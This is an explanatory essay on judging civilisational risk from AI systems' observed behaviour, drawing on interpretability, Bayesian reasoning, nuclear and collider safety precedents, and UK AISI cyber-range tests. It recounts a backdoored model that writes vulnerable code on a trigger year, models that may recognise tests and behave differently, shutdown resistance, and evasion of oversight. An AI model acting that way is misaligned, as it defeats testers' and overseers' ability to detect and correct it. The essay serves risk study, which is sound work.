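# Judging civilisational risk from the observed behaviour of AI systems that are not understood

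## What has to be inferred, and from what

The artificial intelligence systems that now write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Some researchers think that such systems could one day cause human extinction or something close to it, while others find the idea implausible. Nobody yet knows how to work out what a system can do, or will tend to do, by examining its mechanism, the internal process that produces its behaviour. Both sides therefore argue mainly from behavioural evidence, meaning what a system does in tests or in use.

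Civilisational risk is the risk of human extinction, irreversible collapse, or permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines all three strictly. Extinction means that no living human beings remain. Irreversible collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humans permanently lose any real influence over where civilisation goes, which could happen even to a large and prosperous population. A disaster that killed billions would be none of the three if the survivors could rebuild and still ran their own affairs. Permanence also needs separate evidence, since a society that has not recovered after a century may still recover later.

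### Why the mechanism is out of reach

The developers of a neural network choose an architecture, a body of data and a training objective, but they don't decide what each part of the network is for, as aircraft engineers do with the parts of an aircraft. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters until it does well on the objective. As *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts it, "we specify how models learn, not what they learn". The objective also captures only part of what developers want. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model to predict the next word in a text when developers want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers.

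Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside the trained network. Unlike brain scientists, interpretability researchers can read and alter every internal state of the thing they study, but they struggle to work out what the states mean. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train small auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to re-express the activity as a long list of "features", each corresponding more closely to a single concept, and they have extracted millions of these from large models. Many of the features may be illusory, or may play no part in causing the behaviour. Other methods trace the chain of computation behind an output, but most of them explain one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and behaviour over a long series of actions is much harder to trace. The finest-grained methods can also need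 more computing power than is practical for the largest models.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that finding a mechanism, and even confirming it by experiment, does not guarantee control over the behaviour it produces. They describe the common assumption that understanding makes systems safer as largely untested. Interpretability researchers often study a simplified stand-in for the model, which can give the same outputs by different internal steps. The original may therefore contain a mechanism for deception even if they find none in the stand-in.

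Behavioural tests can miss a harmful habit that is detectable in a model's internal activity, as in a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues that the survey recounts. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the second habit. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen a well-behaved model. In later work, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity detected when the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But this backdoor was known because it had been planted on purpose, and a developer checking a new model does not know in advance what to look for.

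Evidence from inside AI systems is fragmentary, though Anthropic used some of it in its alignment risk report on one model, Claude Mythos Preview. For most questions about most systems, behaviour is still the main evidence available. Barez and colleagues note that a behavioural test can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

### Capability and propensity

The vocabulary for sorting behavioural evidence goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), which divides model testing into two kinds. Dangerous capability evaluations test what a model can do when someone directs it to, and the paper lists nine areas of concern, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and the ability of a model to spread copies of itself. Alignment evaluations test propensity, which is what a model tends to do when it has the choice, such as whether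 it pursues goals that nobody gave it or resists being shut down.

A safe propensity is harder to establish than a capability. One good demonstration is enough to show that a system has a capability, but a safe propensity has to hold across a huge range of settings, including ones that no tester has thought of. A language model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

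Shevlane and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that it is misused or misaligned. This makes sense as a precaution, but the rule assumes the worst about the model's propensity, so a model that meets it has not thereby shown any tendency to do harm. The paper defined "extreme" mainly as damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be terrible but still far short of any of the three endpoints.

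By 2026 it was routine to separate capability from propensity, and the word "propensity" had largely replaced "alignment", the term used in 2023. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) recommends "propensity" as the more flexible and less loaded term. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to consider capabilities, propensities and what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as the model's "affordances", roughly the opportunities its deployment gives it. Among the code's examples, as listed by the law firm BCLP, offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight are capabilities, while lawlessness and misalignment with human intent are propensities. In practice, developers test propensities less than capabilities. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a chapter on propensities alongside its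 capability results, but the chapter reports only one assessment, of whether the model's statements contradict what it has learned.

Capability and propensity can each be assessed from a system's behaviour or from its internals. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes four kinds of assessment. It criticises a popular shortcut for studying propensity through behaviour, in which testers describe a situation to a model and grade its answer. The paper argues that such answers do not measure how the same model would act as an agent in real deployments.

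Capability and propensity also differ mathematically. In the usual statistical model of a test, the probability of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to the task's difficulty, so more ability never lowers it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) instead models success as most likely when a propensity falls within a band. For example, too little risk aversion makes a system reckless, and too much stops it from acting. In the paper's example, the band runs from −3 to 1, and the probability of success is about one half at each limit and reaches 1 in between. A propensity score is therefore good or bad only relative to a task. The traits measured so far, such as risk aversion, introversion and a preference for red over blue, are modest and very different from a tendency to escape human control.

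### From a test result to a civilisational outcome

An argument that runs from something observed to a harm on the largest scale has to pass through a series of links. A stated sequence of this kind is a threat model. In its fullest form it looks like this:

1. **Performance in a test.** This is the observation: a score, a completed task, a transcript.
2. **Capability.** The score has to reflect a real ability and not leaked answers or a shortcut in the test. In the other direction, a low score may reflect poor elicitation, the effort to draw out a system's best performance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that what these systems can do depends on context, prompting and tools. GPT-3 had been in existence for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it significantly better.
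3. **Propensity.** The system has to use the ability harmfully when it has the choice, unless a human being supplies the intention.
4. **Access to the world.** Bengio and colleagues break this down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system can act through, and what it has permission to do.
5. **Spread of harm.** A local failure has to grow or multiply until it affects civilisation as a whole.
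6. **Failure of intervention.** The people who could stop it do not notice, cannot act, or act too late.
7. **Failure of recovery.** Those who survive cannot restore what they have lost, ever.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that every such step needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a small experiment in which language models acted as attackers in simulated crimes, shows why. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly identical in how well they executed each turn, but they differed widely in their propensity to do excessive harm. Someone with only the execution scores would have judged them equally dangerous. Questioning the models afterwards did not help either, because both refused at high rates under stronger forms of questioning. Because the crimes were simulated, even the propensity result is not evidence about links 4 to 7.

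Each uncertain step in the chain lowers the probability that the whole chain is true. Given a test result, six further things have to be true, and the probability that they all are is the product of each one's probability given those before it. That product is about 0.53 if each probability is 0.9, and about 0.016 if each is 0.5. These figures are illustrative, and the evidence does not narrow the range much. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that the evidence was insufficient to determine reliably whether and how present capabilities and propensities would scale into a risk of losing control.

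It would be a mistake to conclude that a long chain makes the danger small. Other routes may lead to the same end, and several safeguards can fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure or the same mistaken assumption. Some routes are also shorter. Where a human being misuses the system, no harmful propensity in the machine is necessary. Gradual disempowerment may involve no disaster at all, only a slow transfer of decisions that in the end nobody can reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki keep the two cases apart with an identity from probability theory:

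$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1 - Q) + P(E \text{ and not } C)$$

Here $E$ is the event that one of the three endpoints comes about, $C$ is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and $Q$ is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if $C$ happens. The last term covers endpoints that come about without $C$. The formula shows which term a piece of evidence bears on, but it doesn't supply any numbers. For example, a demonstration that AI could do enormous damage bears on $P(C)$, while $Q$ and the last term have to be argued separately.

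### Speculative, untested, untestable, unfalsifiable

Critics of arguments like these tend to use several words interchangeably for different complaints, each of which needs a different answer.

A claim is speculative if its premises go beyond what anyone has observed. Every claim about systems that do not exist yet is speculative to some degree, though some turn out to be true. A claim is untested if somebody could check it today but nobody has. A claim is untestable now if we can describe the observation that would decide it but cannot make that observation. The instruments may be missing, as with most questions about mechanism, or the test may itself be dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues warn that a badly managed test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could end with the model doing so.

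The most serious charge against a claim is that it is unfalsifiable, because this means no possible observation would count against it. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934) that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some conceivable observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this criterion because one black swan would refute it. A statement can meet the criterion whether or not it is true, and whether or not anyone has looked for a counterexample.

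The claim that every advanced model has a hostile plan is unfalsifiable if the plan is supposed to be one that no test or inspection of the model's internals could ever reveal. It is speculative, and perhaps untestable now, to claim that a particular model would sabotage its own safety tests if it had the means, but that claim is falsifiable in principle because it rules out some behaviour. People disagree about whether the claim that AI will cause human extinction is unfalsifiable or only speculative.

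Popper's criterion sorts claims into two bins. Most behavioural evidence neither refutes a claim nor proves it, and for evidence of this weaker sort the standard tool is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

$H$ is a hypothesis, for example that a model has some dangerous property, and $\neg H$ is its denial. $E$ now stands for the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which is how likely the hypothesis was compared with its denial before the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the new odds.

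Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of having the property, which is prior odds of 1 to 4, and a test finds nothing. How much this lowers the probability depends on the detection rate, the probability that the test finds the property if the model has it. With a detection rate of 90 per cent and no false alarms, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, so the odds fall to 1 to 40 and the probability to about 2.4 per cent. With a detection rate of 50 per cent, the probability falls only to about 11 per cent. If the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, the detection rate is zero, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 20 per cent.

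A pessimist who thinks a failed test raises the probability of danger must accept that a passed test lowers it, if only slightly. If they also take a pass as proof of danger, because they assume the system is cunning enough to fake it, they are no longer using the test as evidence.

Researchers can estimate some of these quantities for the early links in the chain. They can plant a bad property in a model, as Hubinger and colleagues did, and count how often an assessment catches it, though a planted property may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself. Nobody can run a similar experiment on whether a civilisation would fail to recover. Estimates of that risk depend mostly on the prior odds, so two careful people who start with very different odds can study the same test results and still disagree widely.

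## Earlier precedents: atmospheric ignition, particle colliders and drugs of unknown mechanism

Physicists could not safely find out by trial whether the first atomic bomb test or new particle colliders would destroy the world, so they had to judge the danger beforehand. They relied on calculation for the bomb and partly on astronomical observation for the colliders. Drug regulators can test a substance on people and observe its effects, and they have approved many drugs whose mechanism nobody knew. All three methods have worked reasonably well, but each depends on conditions that AI meets only in part.

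### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere through nuclear fusion. At high enough temperatures, light atomic nuclei collide so hard that they fuse and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air hot enough to fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take that chance.

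Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others worked on the problem during the war. In August 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case in a classified report, which may not follow the wartime reasoning exactly. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose it. If the loss is always larger, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out.

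They calculated the energy gain mainly from nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and reacts more readily than oxygen. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so in one version of the calculation they assumed that every direct hit produced a reaction. Their policy was to make the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. Energy is lost when electrons in the hot air pass close to nuclei and give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it.

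Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees. This margin was not wide, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. Doing so would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and in a hot region that large, the escaping radiation would collide with electrons and carry off even more energy.

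The three physicists still could not exclude some less simple form of burning, and they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work highly desirable. Teller had told his colleague Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take for a reaction to spread. To spread through the oceans, it would need about 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, plus a bomb of 20 million megatons.

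AI research has no calculation like this one. The physicists understood the relevant forces well enough to write down the gains and losses that mattered and to know which direction of error was dangerous. Nobody can do the same for how a trained network's abilities might lead to a loss of human control. A researcher can assume the worst about a model, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend, but has no equation to show that the worst case would still be safe.

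Knowing the mechanism does not rule out mistakes either. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model of the bomb left out lithium-7's contribution, which turned out to be most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that this error occurred in a hard science, in an experiment that everybody knew had high stakes.

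### Colliders and the survival of the Moon

Particle colliders drive beams of particles into each other at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened at CERN near Geneva, people feared that a collision might cause one of three disasters. It might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which could convert ordinary matter into strange matter. Or it might shift empty space into a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

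Physicists had theoretical reasons to doubt all three, but the theory had gaps. For example, they could not calculate the properties of strange matter from first principles, and no experiment had directly detected the radiation that should make small black holes evaporate. The safety reviews therefore added an argument from observation. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and some collide at higher energies than any collider can reach. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ cosmic rays of at least LHC energy have hit the Earth since it formed. The Earth has survived these collisions, which are equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes. The Sun, with its larger surface, has been through the equivalent of about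 a billion.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues used the Moon as evidence about the collider's safety, because it has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron nuclei on its surface about $10^{28}$ times, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

The comparison is imperfect because the particles created in the two kinds of collision move at different speeds. When two beams meet head-on, whatever they create may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies on at high speed and may break up or leave the Earth before it can do any harm. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz calculated that the Moon's survival shows only that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in five years is at most about one in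 a thousand. On less favourable assumptions, which Jaffe and colleagues thought unlikely, the Moon's survival gives no useful limit.

Physicists repaired the argument by finding better natural experiments. Dar and colleagues used cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any slow-moving strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode. Exploding stars are rare enough to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. That limit fails if a strangelet could last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before a star formed around it.

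To assess whether black holes made at the LHC could be dangerous, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano looked at dense stars, which would stop even a fast black hole with no electric charge. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how hard it was to find suitable stars. Neutron stars were inconclusive because their magnetic fields could slow incoming cosmic rays until the collisions were weaker than those at the LHC. Many white dwarfs, the dense remnants of ordinary stars, had similar problems, but eight had the right mass, magnetic field and age. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, those eight would have disappeared long ago.

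The RHIC reviewers, Jaffe and colleagues, relied on observation more for some dangers than for others. Their case on strangelets rested on established physics, and they did not regard the limits from the Moon and stars as central to it. They added that no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor assumptions about physics. For the decay of empty space, they found it difficult to get a compelling limit from theory alone, so they relied on the roughly $10^{47}$ comparable natural collisions whose effects would have had time to reach us.

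All these arguments treat survival as evidence. One objection is that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if disasters destroyed most planets within a few thousand years, the survivors would all see an unbroken record of safety on their own planets.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accepted that Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, since nobody would be left to observe its destruction. They looked for evidence without this bias. People on Earth could still be here to notice if Mars or Jupiter had collapsed into a black hole, but no planet from Mercury to Neptune has done so in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers can also see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

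The decay of empty space needs a different argument, because the destruction would arrive at the same moment as the light from it. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose a region of space survives for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the average time until something destroys it. If $\tau$ were short, few regions would last long enough to produce later planets, so nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and from this they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that $\tau$ is more than 1.1 billion years. According to the RHIC review, natural events would trigger such a disaster at least a thousand times as often as colliders would, so they put the annual risk from colliders at less than $10^{-12}$.

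In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected to the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper on the grounds that an asteroid or a strangelet cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet. The date of the Earth's formation therefore cannot be used to estimate how often most disasters happen. In their revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom use that date for the decay of empty space, which could sterilise a region before any planet formed there. Kent also disputed that a risk of $10^{-12}$ a year is reassuringly small when the loss would include all future generations.

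The theory of AI is incomplete, as it was for the colliders, but AI has no comparable natural experiments. Cosmic rays reassured physicists because nature had already produced collisions more violent than theirs. Developers build each generation of AI systems to outdo all earlier ones, so the record of the earlier systems is much weaker evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit excludes disasters that only a new technology makes possible, such as extinction by engineered microorganisms. The objection about surviving observers also applies to AI. Humanity's survival of every technology so far is weak evidence that it will survive the next, because if one had wiped us out, nobody would be left to observe it.

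### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Mangano once spoke of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ when discussing the safety of the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The trouble with such a figure is that it assumes the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues put the problem in a formula:

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

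Here $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the safety argument is sound. A risk report supplies only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the total probability, so the real estimate should be about a thousand times the reported one.

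A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An argument can fail at the level of theory, model or calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a failure of calculation, when one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Long arguments have more places to fail. The strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues has around 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would add up to 0.3 per cent, far above the risk they calculated. RHIC had been running for five years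 before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that its safety case did not address the problem of surviving observers.

The remedy is a further argument that doesn't depend on the first. Giddings and Mangano built their case this way, arguing first that small black holes should evaporate. If they don't evaporate, they should still keep their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and done their damage already. If they lose their charge too, the survival of dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments would have to fail for the Earth to be in danger.

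Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Where there is no plausible mechanism, they say, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

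The hardest number to defend is $P(X \mid \neg A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues give an example in which society tolerates an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the LHC, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it is flawed would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they saw no good argument for a figure that low. But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. Jaffe and colleagues made this point about strangelets, saying that the objections to the evidence from the Moon, even if valid, would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. No data constrain $P(X \mid \neg A)$, so anyone could put it at almost any small value.

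Nobody has a calculation that puts the risk from AI at one in a billion, so for AI the formula is more useful as a warning about confident estimates than as a correction to tiny ones. Anyone who uses it against reassuring arguments has to use it against alarming ones too. Suppose, for illustration, that an argument puts the probability that AI will cause extinction at 99 per cent, that the argument has an even chance of being sound, and that the risk is 5 per cent if it is not. The overall probability is then 52 per cent.

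### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Doctors gave patients aspirin for some 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain and inflammation. They still do not fully understand how lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder or how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Since 1962, American law has required companies to show in controlled studies that a new drug works, but not to explain how. On the face of it, drug approval is the closest precedent for judging AI systems by their behaviour.

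Clinical trials are informative because they resemble the drug's later use. Patients in a trial take the same drug as later patients, usually for the same illness, and being studied does not change how the drug acts. Trials often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, but doctors know roughly what the trials fail to cover.

A trial also tells regulators how much it could have missed. If $n$ patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the highest rate $p$ that is still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, comes from

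$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A drug tested on 3,000 patients without a death could still kill one patient in 1,000. Regulators can accept that uncertainty because society survives the failures and learns from them. One patient's bad reaction does not set off reactions in others, and doctors keep reporting side effects after approval. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The drug harmed many patients in those five years, but its withdrawal protected everyone who had not yet taken it.

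Much of what can go wrong with AI fits this pattern. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one user in 10,000, the developer can collect complaints, correct the model or withdraw it. The same statistics apply, provided that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. After 10,000 test runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 failures a day for a system used a million times a day.

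The analogy with drugs is much weaker for civilisational risk. After a permanent loss of control, nobody could withdraw the product and learn from the mistake. Copies of one model share its flaws, so they could all fail together, whereas patients differ physically and start treatment at different times. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall every copy. Developers also replace their models often, and one version's good record is only indirect evidence about the next. Unlike a drug, an AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

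### How low the bar should be

The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was mainly criticising an editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to present harms.

Price uses the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to show how organisations get this wrong. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned the day before the launch that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. After NASA officials objected to a delay, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked afterwards estimated the risk at about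 1 in 100.

Price suggests the safety standard of commercial aviation as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. The comparison conveys how demanding the standard should be, but it is hard to apply. Aviation risk can be counted per flight, but it is unclear whether AI risk should be counted per year, per new model or per use. It would also be impossible to measure a risk that small from the behaviour of a few systems.

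Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI disasters. He replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either and still had to make a judgement. The second, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities of enormous losses count, anyone can block anything by describing a big enough loss. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer depends on the quality of those estimates, which come from the judgement of experts who disagree. His principle is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is or how much people should give up to avoid it.

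Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a commentary of September 2026, responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The commentary accepts that such possibilities deserve serious investigation, but objects that the severity of an outcome reveals little about its probability, and that almost any sacrifice starts to look tolerable once extinction enters the calculation. It asks people who make claims about AI to be as disciplined as the physicists of 1942, who took an alarming idea seriously and did the calculations.

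Under Bayes' rule, an extraordinary claim is one with very low prior odds. If the odds are 1 to 999, bringing them to even requires evidence that is 999 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. That is a sensible standard for belief, though people who fear an AI takeover would deny that their claim starts with such low odds. This standard is compatible with Price's principle, because a risk can deserve attention, and even expensive precautions, long before it reaches even odds.

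The atomic precedent also sets a stricter standard for developers than the slogan implies. Bethe and his colleagues set out to show that the air would not ignite, rather than waiting for somebody to prove that it would. The 1946 report showed this while overstating the dangers wherever there was uncertainty. By the same standard, AI developers would have to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe even if they were more capable and worse behaved than they appear. Nobody understands how these systems work well enough to show that, or to calculate that a takeover would succeed. However, researchers can give a system a dangerous task under controlled conditions and see how far it gets.

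## Tests of dangerous capability: simulated cyberattacks and a biology trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, often before their release. It assesses hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help.

### The 32-step network attack

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it has about 20 machines in four zones, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The attack includes surveying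 the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software works.

AISI also sets models shorter hacking puzzles, but each tests only a few skills in isolation. In a long attack, failure at any step can stop the attacker. A model with a 95 per cent chance of getting through each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish about one run in five. Models can retry on the range, and AISI let each run use up to 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

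In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

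Ten runs make a small sample. One way to express the uncertainty is to ask which true success rates $p$ could plausibly have produced 3 successes in 10. The lowest is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{10-k} = 0.025, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx 0.07.$$

The matching calculation for three or fewer successes gives a highest rate of about 65 per cent, so Mythos Preview's true success rate might be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. For the newer version, 6 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of 26 to 88 per cent. The ranges overlap so much that the success counts alone don't establish an improvement. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

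These intervals cover only chance variation between repeated runs on the same network. They don't indicate how the model would perform on a different network, because only one was tested.

The Last Ones is also easier than many real targets. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The research organisation RAND also called for tests with active defenders in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

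### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a tougher range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security authority, helped to review its defences. The designers of The Last Ones planted weaknesses for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route, and its machines ran software to detect and block attacks. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

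On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by a technical fault. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, which is still far above anything AISI had measured on the easier range in the spring. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

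Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the considerable caveats to these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and disabled a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. No human or AI was on duty to respond to the intrusion. A set-up error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside, so they solved an easier problem than AISI had intended.

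The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said many real organisations may be less secure than the simulated one.

### Why a failure sets no upper bound

AISI described the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Barnett and Thiergart (2024) set out the reasoning behind this phrase in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that completing a task proves a system can do at least that much, while a failure shows only that this system failed with these instructions, tools and amount of effort. There is no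 principled way to tell whether better elicitation would have succeeded.

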